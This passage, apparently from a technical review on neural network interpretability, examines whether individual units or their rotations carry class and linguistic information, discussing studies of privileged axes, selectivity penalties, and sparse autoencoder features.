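Here $i(j)$ is the axis matched to unit $j$, $\rho$ is the correlation, and $\sigma_j$ is 1 or −1 to allow for negative matches. If randomly rotating $X$ lowers the score, the original axes matched better than random ones.

*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), by Khosla and colleagues, applied this approach to image and sound networks and to the sensory areas of the brain's cortex. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes consistently matched better across these systems than randomly rotated axes did. Their match was also much closer to the best possible under any rotation than it is in language models.

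The brain results support the view that this preference isn't limited to one kind of artificial network. But they concern recurrence, so they don't show that a unit in an image network represents one nameable thing.

### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues tested 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers and three were Mamba models, which have a residual stream but no attention. They recorded the residual stream while each model read 627 sentences, and averaged it over the words in each sentence. They scored the coordinates in their native basis, after random rotation, and after the best rotation they could find.

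#### Other models and brains

The comparison between models paired one 160-million-parameter Pythia model with each of the other models and with a second copy trained from a different seed. The average score was 0.27 for the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The native axes scored higher in all 12 pairs, by 0.021 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027. The two Pythia models had the highest native score, at 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as in the other pairs.

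The effect is consistent but small. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of a unit's variance and a correlation of 0.25 for about 6%, so most of the agreement between matched axes doesn't depend on the native basis.

The brain comparison used scans of nine people reading the same sentences, and matched model coordinates to voxels (small blocks of brain tissue) in areas that respond to language. With the most reliable voxels, random rotation lowered the score from 0.065 to 0.054 in one set of sentences and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. These scores are low partly because the scans are noisy. Even in these voxels, two scans of the same person reading the same sentences had an average correlation of only 0.09 in one set and 0.13 in the other.

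With all the language voxels, the scores for the first set of sentences were 0.037 after random rotation, 0.044 on the native axes and 0.057 after the best rotation. For the other set, they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both sets, the native axes scored about a third of the way from a random basis to the best one found.

De Varda and colleagues plot the best scores for comparisons between models without stating the values, but they describe the gap between the native and best scores as large. The best rotation scored higher than the native basis for every model and every target.

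#### Linguistic labels

They also matched coordinates to labels, which is closest to measuring how much class information a single unit provides. Three tests used pairs of sentences or words in which only one is acceptable, covering the endings of invented words, 12 points of grammar, and whether one noun names a category that includes another. Two other tests used people's ratings of 13,372 words on three emotional qualities and on how strongly each word relates to six senses. The table gives average correlations with the best-matching axis, or differences between those correlations.

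| Target | Native minus random | Models where native was better | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

De Varda and colleagues found the advantage at all four depths they checked. Across these five targets, the other models and the two sets of brain scans, the average difference was positive in all 32 cases. In grammar, the advantage seemed larger for irregular forms and agreement than for purely structural rules, such as those for what a pronoun can refer to.

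The high scores in the last column need careful interpretation because a rotation can turn any direction into an axis. With a single label, the best rotation only has to find the direction that correlates most strongly with that label, much as a linear probe does. The gap between the native and best scores for labels therefore mostly confirms that one unit predicts labels much less well than a linear probe.

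De Varda and colleagues also fitted a single rotation to all the labels at once and got nearly the same scores, with no difference larger than 0.015. They conclude that one basis can suit all 23 targets. But the models have hundreds of dimensions, so there was plenty of room to give each target its own axis. Matching one model to another with a rotation is harder, because the rotation has to fit all the other model's units at once.

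The search for the best rotation started from the native basis and ran for 50 passes. It may have missed a better rotation, so the true gap could be larger.

#### Could variance explain the difference?

Part of the native basis's advantage could come from a few coordinates that vary far more than the rest, even if those coordinates carry no special meaning. A random rotation mixes them into every new axis, so the axes resemble each other and provide fewer distinct patterns that could match the target.

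De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of every sentence, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because these had enormous activations that inflated the results. They also standardised each coordinate. Doing this before the rotation would largely remove the problem, but they don't say whether they did it before or after.

When they counted only positive correlations as matches, the advantage in the second set of brain scans became marginal, but their other conclusions stayed the same. They trace the weaker advantage to the largest GPT-2 model, in which all the coordinates in late layers share one strong direction.

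#### Sparser readouts

If the native axes are special, a linear probe might concentrate its weights on fewer axes in the native basis than in a rotated one. De Varda and colleagues fitted linear probes with an L2 penalty to the labels and ratings, and measured the kurtosis of the weights. In every model, the kurtosis was higher in the native basis than random rotation could explain.

This fits the idea that sparse probes can benefit from native axes, but it doesn't show how few units are enough. A random rotation tends to make the weights look normally distributed, so native weights can stand out even if they are only moderately uneven. De Varda and colleagues suggest that sparse readouts reduce interference between features, but didn't test this.

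#### Growth during training

A comparison of pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed tracked when the preference develops. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 29 points in training. Before training, the native axes matched 0.003 better than random ones on average, which wasn't significantly different from zero. By the end of training, the difference had grown to between 0.009 and 0.017, depending on model size. The largest increase came after about 60 billion tokens of text.

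The architecture alone therefore contributes little. In the four larger sizes, the native score peaked early, fell and then partly recovered, while the difference between the native and random scores slowly grew. Someone who tracked only the native score might have concluded that the native axes were becoming less special.

### Training seeds that seem to rotate the basis

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters and different random seeds. For one model and each of the other eight, McCann found the rotation $R$ that best maps one set of residual activations onto the other:

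$$R=\arg\min_{O^\top O=I}\|A_2O-A_1\|_F$$

Here $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two activation matrices after subtracting their means, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the models used the same coordinates for the same things, $R$ would be close to the identity matrix $I$. The distance $\|R-I\|_F$ averaged 31.99, close to the value for a random rotation in 512 dimensions, which is about $\sqrt{2\times512}$, or 32.00. The eigenvalues of $R$, which describe its rotation angles, also looked like those of random rotations.

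These two tests can't distinguish a random rotation from a reordering of the units. If the second model had exactly the same units as the first, shuffled at random, every unit would have a perfect counterpart in the other model. Yet the distance from the identity would be about 31.97, and the eigenvalues would also be spread almost evenly over all angles.

A further result in the paper is stronger evidence that the two models' units are far from matching one to one. McCann looked for the reordering of units closest to $R$ and found one at a distance of 29.6, only about 7% less than 32.0. According to McCann, a random rotation would come equally close to the best of so many reorderings. I calculate from the distance of 29.6 that the average entry of $R$ between matched units is about 0.14, where identical units would give 1.

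But this doesn't rule out the small preference that de Varda and colleagues found in the same family of models. An average difference in correlation of 0.009 to 0.017 might easily be too small to notice in the distance between two large matrices. The least-squares fit also gives most weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, and it estimates the others less reliably.

McCann provides better support for a related claim, that models trained from different seeds have similar activations after a rotation. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which learns its own directions for describing activations, on one model and applied it to another. Without a rotation it worked badly, and in the deeper layers its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activations. After the fitted rotation, it recovered 85% to 99% of the variance, depending on the layer. Some differences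 remained, with an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 between the same learned feature's activity in the two models.

### Where theory expects matching units

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) study when two networks must develop the same units. They assume that an affine map (linear plus a shift) turns the inputs of a ReLU layer in one network into those of the corresponding layer in the other, and that another affine map does the same at the next layer. Under these assumptions, they prove that every unit the task uses in the first network must match one in the second, apart from its scale.

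The proof relies on the bend in ReLU. A unit switches on where its input crosses zero, and if the next layer uses the unit, the slope of that layer's inputs changes there. An affine map can stretch or shift those inputs, but it can't create or remove a change of slope. Units in the two networks must therefore switch on in the same places, and two units that do so can differ only in scale.

The theorem also gives a minimum for the share of units that match:

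$$\text{share of matched units}\ge\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the first network's layer, and $m$ is the smallest number that such a network could use in that layer and still solve the task as well. If a task needs at least 200 of a layer's 256 units, at least 78% of them must match. A harder task leaves less freedom to choose different units.

A second theorem shows that if two networks agree at a late layer, up to an affine map, the matching extends back through the earlier layers. It assumes that the networks have no redundant units and that their weights avoid certain rare combinations. Yamins and Nayebi leave it to future work to check whether trained networks meet these conditions. The redundancy that Amjad and colleagues found in their CIFAR-10 networks suggests that some don't. Godfrey and colleagues also found a weaker correspondence between networks from different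 seeds than the theorem predicts under ideal conditions.

For transformers, the theory treats the residual stream differently from the parts that add to it. One of these parts is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which applies an activation function to each of its units separately. Yamins and Nayebi find that matching units should occur in the MLP and, in a suitable form, in the attention heads, but that the theory gives no reason to expect the coordinates of the residual stream to be special.

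Yamins and Nayebi use this to reinterpret a negative result by Kapoor and colleagues (2025), who looked for privileged axes in vision transformers. They argue that tests on residual coordinates or on the classification token would miss privileged axes located elsewhere. This is plausible, but it remains a prediction until someone runs the same matching tests on the MLP units.

De Varda and colleagues found a preference in the residual stream, which the theory doesn't predict. The finding is still compatible with the theory, which gives only sufficient conditions for units to match, so other influences could also make them match. The Adam optimiser is an obvious candidate, since the theory doesn't cover how the optimiser reaches a solution.

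De Varda and colleagues suggest how the two accounts might fit together. Adam scales the updates separately for each weight that carries an MLP unit's output to a residual coordinate. If this causes some coordinates to get most of their input from only a few MLP units, those coordinates would respond to much the same things as those units. Independently trained models with similar MLP units would then have somewhat similar residual coordinates. One could test this by checking whether the residual coordinates that match best across models depend on MLP units that also match well.

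## How can a study tell whether class selectivity was removed or only rotated?

Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity throughout training to test whether networks need to learn selective units. The units became much less selective, yet the networks classified images about as well as those trained without the penalty, and sometimes better. But the class selectivity index only measures selectivity along the unit axes, so the penalty might have rotated class-selective directions away from those axes without removing them.

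### The selectivity penalty

The usual training loss for a classifier is cross-entropy. Leavitt and Morcos add a term based on the mean selectivity index, $\mu_{SI}$:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_c y_c\log\hat y_c-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_c$ is the network's probability for class $c$. They average the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate. When $\alpha$ is negative, selectivity raises the loss, so training reduces selectivity; a positive $\alpha$ promotes it. Gradient descent can adjust the index together with the cross-entropy because the index changes smoothly with the weights.

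They left out the output layer, which has to be class-selective for the network to classify its inputs. For most architectures, they trained 20 networks with different random seeds at each value of $\alpha$.

In ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a penalty of $\alpha=-1$ lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%, the highest found. Every penalty tested between −0.1 and −2.5 improved accuracy. At $\alpha=-3$, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was no longer significantly different from that of ordinary networks. Beyond −3.5, stronger penalties lowered accuracy more and more.

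Reducing class selectivity didn't improve the accuracy of ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, but even large reductions lowered it only slightly. Reducing mean selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy. The first significant drop in accuracy came at $\alpha=-1$, where selectivity had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07. Reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only two points. In a version of VGG16, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about one point.

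The gain in ResNet18 doesn't prove that selectivity was harmful, because a network that gets only half of its test images right may benefit from almost any penalty that reduces overfitting. The CIFAR-10 results show that a network can classify well with very little selectivity in its units.

The effect of penalising selectivity also depended on depth. Penalising it only in the first three layers improved ResNet18 and had little or no effect on ResNet20. Penalising it only in the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet20 worse. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones.

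### Promoting selectivity

Making the units more selective lowered accuracy in every architecture, even at the smallest value tested, $\alpha=0.1$. ResNet20 lost five percentage points at $\alpha=0.7$, and ResNet18 fell to about 25% accuracy at $\alpha=5$.

Side effects of promoting selectivity could have caused some of this damage. In ResNet20, it produced many dead units, which output zero for every input and can no longer learn. Leavitt and Morcos therefore repeated the experiment with leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of setting them to zero. No units died, but accuracy still collapsed. At $\alpha=0.7$, most units were still active for at least 80% of images, so they did not get a high index by staying silent for nearly all of them. Almost every unit also changed its preferred class at least once during training, so the reward had not locked these units into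 the first class they preferred.

They conclude that class selectivity in individual units is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for good performance. The experiments with positive $\alpha$ directly support the claim that it is not sufficient. The claim that it is not strictly necessary can mean two things. If the penalised networks only rotated their selective directions, networks need such directions but don't need to align them with units. If the directions disappeared, networks don't need them in any basis.

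### How a network could hide selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos point out that a network could satisfy their penalty on class selectivity by rotating the selectivity off the unit axes, or by some other linear transformation, instead of removing it. The next layer could then recover the old directions by combining units.

Adding a constant to every activation would also lower the index, but the next layer could subtract it and leave the rest of the network's computation unchanged.

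Leavitt and Morcos's precision measurements suggest that this isn't the main explanation. Adding a constant can't change precision, which depends only on which images activate a unit most, yet the penalty consistently lowered both precision and the index. They also report similar effects with mutual information. But a rotation can lower precision too, so they needed separate controls for rotation.

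### Comparing networks by canonical correlation

The first control uses canonical correlation analysis to measure the distance between two sets of activations. Invertible linear maps don't change this distance, so it would be zero if the penalty had only rotated the activations.

Networks trained in the same way still differ because of their random seeds. Leavitt and Morcos therefore measured the distances among the 20 penalised networks at each value of $\alpha$ (190 pairs) and compared them with the distances between those networks and 20 ordinary ones (400 pairs). If the penalty only rotated the activations, the two sets of distances should be similar.

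Penalised networks were further from ordinary networks than from each other at every penalty in ResNet20, and at every penalty except the weakest, −0.1, in ResNet18. The difference grew as the penalty got stronger.

This is good evidence that the penalty did more than rotate the activations, but canonical correlation analysis doesn't use the class labels. If a network rotated its class directions off the unit axes and also changed how it encodes background textures, its distance from ordinary networks would increase even though all its class selectivity remained in another basis.

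The baseline is also incomplete because it comes only from penalised networks. If ordinary networks differ more from one another than penalised ones do, that alone could make the distances between the two groups large. Comparing ordinary networks with one another would show whether penalised networks lie outside the normal range for ordinary networks.

### Searching for the most selective rotation

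The second control looks for hidden selectivity directly. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos take the activations $A_{\text{val}}$ on validation images and search for an $N\times N$ matrix $W$ that minimises

$$1-\mathrm{SI}(A_{\text{val}}W)\quad\text{with}\quad W^\top W=I$$

where SI is the mean index over the columns of $A_{\text{val}}W$, the new axes. They then apply $W$ to the test images and compute the index there, which guards against overfitting. They fit a separate matrix for every layer, network and value of $\alpha$.

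The requirement that $W^\top W=I$ keeps the new axes perpendicular. Leavitt and Morcos explain that without it, the search could point every axis along the single most selective direction.

The new axes also have negative values, which the index can't handle. Leavitt and Morcos therefore shift the values in each column so that the lowest is zero.

The optimised axes were more selective than the units at every penalty. But their selectivity fell as the penalty grew in both ResNet18 and ResNet20, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same. Leavitt and Morcos treat the optimised score as an upper bound on selectivity, and conclude from its fall that the penalty reduced selectivity in every basis.

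### Does the optimised score support the conclusion?

The networks kept their class information whether selectivity was removed or only rotated. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 53.60% on 200 balanced classes requires at least 3.1 bits of class information, compared with 2.9 bits for the ordinary network's 51.57%. The same bound applies to the full output of every block, so a lower optimised score can't mean that the layer has lost this information.

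#### The last layers

In a ResNet, the output layer is a linear classifier applied to the averaged feature maps of the last block. Its weights for a class define a direction along which images of that class tend to score higher than others. An accurate network must therefore have class-selective directions in that block, whether or not they align with individual units.

This may be why the optimised score hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that being so close to the output reduces the effect of the penalty. But if the units in those layers did become less selective, rotation would also explain the steady optimised score. Their conclusion about every basis is therefore better supported for the earlier layers.

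#### Errors in the search

The search may fall short of the true maximum, and the shortfall could grow with the penalty. An equal shortfall at every penalty would matter little, because the trend would be the same. But if a strongly penalised network mixes its class directions over many units, a search of 3,500 steps may have further to go than in an ordinary network. The optimised score would then fall even if the true maximum stayed the same.

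The search may also overfit and miss the best rotation, because a rotation of 512 units has 130,816 free parameters and the validation set for Tiny ImageNet has only 10,000 images.

Selectivity can also be hidden in directions that aren't perpendicular to each other. If two selective directions are 20 degrees apart, a rotation can align an axis with either one but not both, although the next layer could easily read both. The control therefore tests for rotation but not for the other linear transformations in the original objection.

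#### The shift to non-negative values

Subtracting a unit's minimum activation changes its index even without a rotation. For example, a unit might have an average activation of 1.2 for its preferred class and 1.0 for the others, and a minimum of 0.8. Its index is 0.09 before the shift and 0.33 after it. Leavitt and Morcos describe the shift for the optimised axes but not for the native scores in the same comparison, so the shift may explain some of the gap between them.

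The native scores in this comparison also seem to differ from those in the main results. In the ResNet18 plot, the labels on the selectivity scale stop at 0.2, but Leavitt and Morcos report a mean of 0.35 for the ordinary network elsewhere. They may have calculated the two sets of scores differently. The discrepancy makes it hard to judge how much selectivity the search recovered.

Another weakness is that the minimum depends on a single input. If the values along an axis are normally distributed, the lowest of 1,000 is typically 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 10,000 is 3.9 below. If the class averages differ only slightly, the larger dataset would therefore lower the shifted index by about a sixth.

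### A check with three units

The search also assumes that a higher mean index means class information is more concentrated. A small example, calculated for this report, shows that this is not always true.

Suppose a layer has three independent units, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first unit is the class and the other two are irrelevant. A new axis with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ has the value

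$$z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$$

Its average is $|w_1|$ for one class and $-|w_1|$ for the other, and its lowest value is $-(|w_1|+|w_2|+|w_3|)$. Subtracting this minimum from both averages and applying the formula for the index gives

$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{|w_1|}{|w_1|+|w_2|+|w_3|}$$

In the native basis, the three units have indices of 1, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.333. Now consider these perpendicular axes:

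$$\begin{aligned}z_1&=0.5x_1+0.866x_2\\ z_2&=0.612x_1-0.354x_2+0.707x_3\\ z_3&=0.612x_1-0.354x_2-0.707x_3\end{aligned}$$

Each axis has an index of 0.366, so by this measure the rotation has spread the class evenly over the axes. The table compares the two bases.

| Measure | Native axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index of each axis | 1, 0, 0 | 0.366, 0.366, 0.366 |
| Mean index | 0.333 | 0.366 |
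| Best accuracy with one threshold | 100%, 50%, 50% | 75%, 75%, 75% |
| Linear probe accuracy | 100% | 100% |

A search for the highest mean index would select the rotated axes, even though the native basis has a perfect class unit and the rotated one doesn't. So in this layer, an optimised score above the native one isn't evidence of hidden selectivity. The same numbers apply to units with values of 0 and 1, because the shift removes the difference.

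Random rotations don't help here either. On a randomly chosen axis, each of the three weights is equally likely to be large, so $|w_1|$ makes up a third of the total on average. The expected mean index after a random rotation is therefore 0.333, exactly the same as in the native basis. With only two units, one of which encodes the class, the mean index is 0.5 after every rotation.

Real layers have many more units and classes, so the example doesn't show that the search by Leavitt and Morcos went wrong in this way. But it does mean a study should report how well the best axes separate each class, not only the mean over all axes.

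It also matters how a study handles negative values. *Feature contamination* (2024) avoids the shift by putting absolute values in the denominator:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu}{|\mu_{\max}|+|\mu|+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class average, $\mu$ is the mean of all the class averages and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The paper applies this score to image models and doesn't use it to compare rotations. It would be a poor choice for that purpose. In the three-unit layer, $\mu$ is zero on every axis, so any axis with a trace of the class scores almost exactly 1. The mean score would rise from 0.333 in the native basis to 1 after the rotation in the table.

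### Later uses of the penalty

If networks can do without selective units, it is unclear why they learn them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated this by studying the first few epochs (passes through the training data). In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It soon fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

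They then applied a strong penalty on selectivity, $\alpha=-20$, to the early and middle layers. When the penalty began at the start of training, accuracy suffered and didn't recover within 60 epochs. When it began between epochs 1 and 5, the networks were almost as accurate as ordinary ones. A network penalized for only the first four epochs caught up by about epoch 20. Promoting selectivity in the early epochs didn't improve accuracy.

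Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units are important in the first epoch and that those in the trained network are largely left over from it. In an ablation test, removing selective units from the early and middle layers did more damage in the first epochs than later, which fits this account. But at every stage, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones.

The penalty might also have been strong enough to disrupt learning regardless of which property it targeted. A network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of 6.9 nats. With $\alpha=-20$, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, so the penalty can be as large as the whole classification loss at the start of training. Consistent with this explanation, a penalty with $\alpha=-1$ from the start made little difference. An equally strong penalty on some other property of the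 units would help to separate the two explanations.

Ranadive and colleagues also measured selectivity only along the unit axes. By epoch 5, a network already has selective directions, so the late penalty may have rotated them away from the unit axes rather than removed them. Their results show that the network no longer needs its selective units by then, but it may still need selective directions.

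Leavitt and Morcos used the penalty again to study robustness. According to a review, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), reducing selectivity made networks more robust to natural changes in images, while promoting it could make them more robust to adversarial attacks, which use the network's gradients to find small changes that cause errors. Leavitt and Morcos also found that activations in early layers occupied more dimensions in less selective networks. A rotation can't change the number of dimensions, so this is further evidence that the penalty does more than rotate the activations.

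### A general recipe

To tell removal from rotation, a study needs four measurements of the same layer, in both the altered networks and ordinary ones:

1. Score the native axes. For each class, find the axis that best separates it from the others on one set of inputs, and compute its AUROC on another. Unlike the selectivity index, AUROC doesn't depend on where zero lies.
2. Repeat this after many random rotations. If the native axes beat the rotated ones in ordinary networks but not in the altered networks, the units have lost their special role.
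3. Search for the rotation with the highest score, again testing on fresh inputs. Start the search from several different rotations, and process the activations in the same way as for the native score.
4. Fit a linear probe to find out how much class information remains readable from all the units together.

De Varda and colleagues used the same three kinds of basis, native, random and optimised, to study language models. Their label results illustrated that optimising a rotation for one label is nearly the same as fitting a linear probe. Optimising the rotation adds something new when many classes must share one set of perpendicular axes.

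We also need to test the search itself, which we can do by running it on an ordinary network's activations after a random rotation. We know that selectivity has only been rotated in this case, so the search should recover at least the native score. If it doesn't, a low optimised score in an altered network is weak evidence that selectivity was removed.

The table shows how to interpret the results when the native score of the altered networks is lower than that of ordinary ones.

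| Best rotation found | Linear probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The network rotated its selective directions away from the units |
| Lower | Unchanged | The class is still linearly readable, but no rotation found puts it on selective axes |
| Lower | Lower | The layer has lost some linearly readable class information |

In the last case, a small nonlinear probe can check whether the information is still there in another form.

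A simpler test can rule out pure rotation without any search. In the notation used for Fisher's ratio, it compares the total spread between classes with the total spread within them:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}$$

Here Tr sums the variances along all axes. Rotation moves variance from one axis to another but keeps both totals the same. In the three-unit layer, the ratio is 0.5 in every basis. If altered networks have a ratio outside the range of ordinary networks with different seeds, they differ by more than a rotation. An unchanged ratio is less informative, because a few directions with large variance can dominate both totals.

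A linear probe on each layer would be the most useful addition to Leavitt and Morcos's experiments. The networks' test accuracy shows that they retained the class information, but not how much of it a linear classifier could extract from the early and middle layers, where the optimised score fell.

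## Do learned features separate classes better than individual units?

Linear probes and searches for selective rotations use the class labels to find their directions. Other methods find new axes from the activations alone. If axes found without labels separate the classes better than the units do, the activations have a structure that isn't aligned with the units.

The evidence so far is mixed. People find the patterns along some learned directions easier to recognise than the patterns of single units. But classifiers that use learned features haven't consistently outperformed ordinary linear probes, and some language-model behaviours depend on no more individual units than learned features.

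### Principal components and the problem with variance

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most. If $\Sigma$ is their covariance, this direction is

$$w_1=\arg\max_{\|w\|=1} w^\top\Sigma w$$

Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier components. A full set of components is a rotation of the units, so it keeps all the class information. A researcher loses information only by keeping the first few components and dropping the rest.

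In the original cat-and-dog example, the first component runs along the two rows of dots and accounts for 73% of the variance, but it carries no class information. The second component accounts for the other 27% and carries all of the class information, which is one bit.

*Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in trained networks. A small network learned two unrelated yes-or-no tasks on lists of 32 binary numbers. The easy task was to report one of the numbers, and the hard task was to report whether four others contained an odd number of 1s. The network did both perfectly on new inputs, and because its last step was linear, a linear readout could recover both answers from its last hidden layer. Yet the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard answer only about 5%. The first few principal components showed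 clear clusters for the easy answer and little sign of the hard one.

Single units had the same bias. Most responded to the easy answer, and even those that encoded the hard one tended to vary more with the easy one. This is partly because networks learn easy tasks first, and training the hard task first narrowed the gap.

Under some conditions, the components with the most variance are also the best for prediction. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves a result of this kind for networks whose later layers preserve all distances between activations, but calls its assumptions extremely stringent. Neural collapse is a more realistic case, in which the first $C-1$ components of the collapsed layer capture most of what separates the classes.

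### Independent and non-negative components

Principal components have to be perpendicular, but the properties a layer encodes may not be. Independent component analysis drops this requirement and looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent of each other as possible. Non-negative matrix factorisation instead approximates the activation matrix as a product of two smaller matrices:

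$$A\approx ZD^\top,\qquad Z\ge 0,\quad D\ge 0$$

Each column of $D$ is a learned direction, and each row of $Z$ gives how strongly one input uses each direction. Because the entries of $D$ and $Z$ are never negative, directions can add but never cancel. This suits ReLU activations, which are also nonnegative.

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues tested these methods on a bank of 28 artificial edge filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase. Independent components recovered all three properties, principal components missed angle, and non-negative factorisation recovered none. In the first layer of the image network InceptionV1, 16 independent components covered all seven properties that Dey and colleagues expected, while 16 principal components covered five. They judged the matches by eye and acknowledge that knowing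 what they hoped to see could have biased them.

### Sparse autoencoders

All of these methods usually produce at most as many axes as there are units. A sparse autoencoder learns many more, but uses only a few of them for each input. It computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

and then tries to reconstruct the activations $h$ from $f$ with a linear map. The entries of $f$ are called latents. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most latents at zero, either through a penalty on their size or through a rule that keeps only the largest.

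A layer with two units and three classes shows why extra axes might help. Suppose the classes lie at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Two perpendicular axes can't give each class its own axis, but three latents can if each points at one class. Each latent is then 1 on inputs from its own class and 0 on the others, because ReLU turns −0.5 into 0.

This works only if few features are present at once. An input that combined all three would lie at (0, 0), where all three latents are zero. Superposition is the idea that networks store more features than they have units and rely on few being present at a time. It predicts that single units will respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

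The latents can't hold more class information than the activations they come from, by the data processing inequality, and an imperfect reconstruction may hold less. But the latents can make that information easier to extract with a linear classifier. For example, the two ReLU units that made the crossed cats and dogs linearly separable have the same form as two latents.

### Principal components against AlexNet's units

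Dey and colleagues later compared principal components with units in AlexNet, in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (first posted in 2020, published in 2025). In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variance, while reaching the same percentage with units took 2,782 of the layer's 4,096. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance units.

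The first result was certain to favour principal components, because no other set of $k$ perpendicular directions can account for more variance. Randomly rotated axes would probably need thousands too, so the count doesn't show that the units are an especially bad basis. The removal test is more informative because it measures an effect on classification. But removing 42 components changes the activations far more than removing 42 units does. Removing equal amounts of variance would be a fairer comparison.

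Dey and colleagues also ran a study with 22 people. For each axis, they generated a row of images moving gradually from one end to the other, and a shuffled copy. Participants had to choose the row that changed coherently. On average, they did better with principal components in every layer. This is evidence that the components are easier to interpret visually, but an axis can show a smooth change in texture without encoding any class information.

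### Which directions do people find coherent?

In a larger study, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues recruited 481 people to compare units with directions from non-negative factorisation. They studied 80 units in each of two networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most, fitted ten directions to the layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

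Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine contrasting images. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

In the first experiment, the contrasting images often came from unrelated categories. Someone could choose the right image by noticing that the other one was a monkey, without seeing what the first nine had in common, so the later experiments used contrasting images from the same or related categories.

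| Network | Contrasting images | Units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The learned directions did better than the units each time, and their scores rose with depth in both networks. They also influenced the networks' outputs at least as much as the units did. The choice of basis also affected the comparison between networks. ResNet-50 was significantly easier to interpret than VGG16 along the learned directions, but the two networks' units did not differ significantly in interpretability.

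Colin and colleagues think that matching the categories only partly solved the problem. The study also had no third group of participants who saw random directions. Szegedy and colleagues thought random directions looked as coherent as units, so it would help to know how they score on this scale.

To measure how closely a learned direction $d$ matches a single unit, Colin and colleagues used the score

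$$\frac{\sqrt N-\|d\|_1/\|d\|_2}{\sqrt N-1}$$

where $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\|d\|_2$ is the length. The score is 1 for a direction that uses one unit and 0 for one that uses all units equally. The averages were 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 512 units, a direction spread evenly over 195 units would score 0.40, and one spread over 166 would score 0.45. Colin and colleagues take the lower score as a sign of more superposition in ResNet-50. The learned directions in both networks are a long way from single units, but they aren't random either. If we made all the weights in a random direction positive, it would score about 0.21. Some of that difference may come from the factorisation, which tends to produce sparse directions.

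### Probes on autoencoder latents

Coherent images don't show how well a feature separates classes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) measured class separation directly on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. The 2025 study used the language model Gemma-2-9B and autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. For each task, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear probe to them with an L1 penalty.

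Their baselines used the original activations and included an ordinary linear probe, a probe on principal components and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, first with only the baselines available and then with the latent probes added. Selecting by validation score avoids favoring an autoencoder that did well on the test set by chance.

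With up to 1,024 training examples, a latent probe was the best method on validation data for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding latent probes slightly lowered the average test score. Latent probes also gave no meaningful gain with few examples or unbalanced classes. When some training labels were wrong, a latent probe did no better than an ordinary linear probe. It often did worse across eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text, for example by being in another language.

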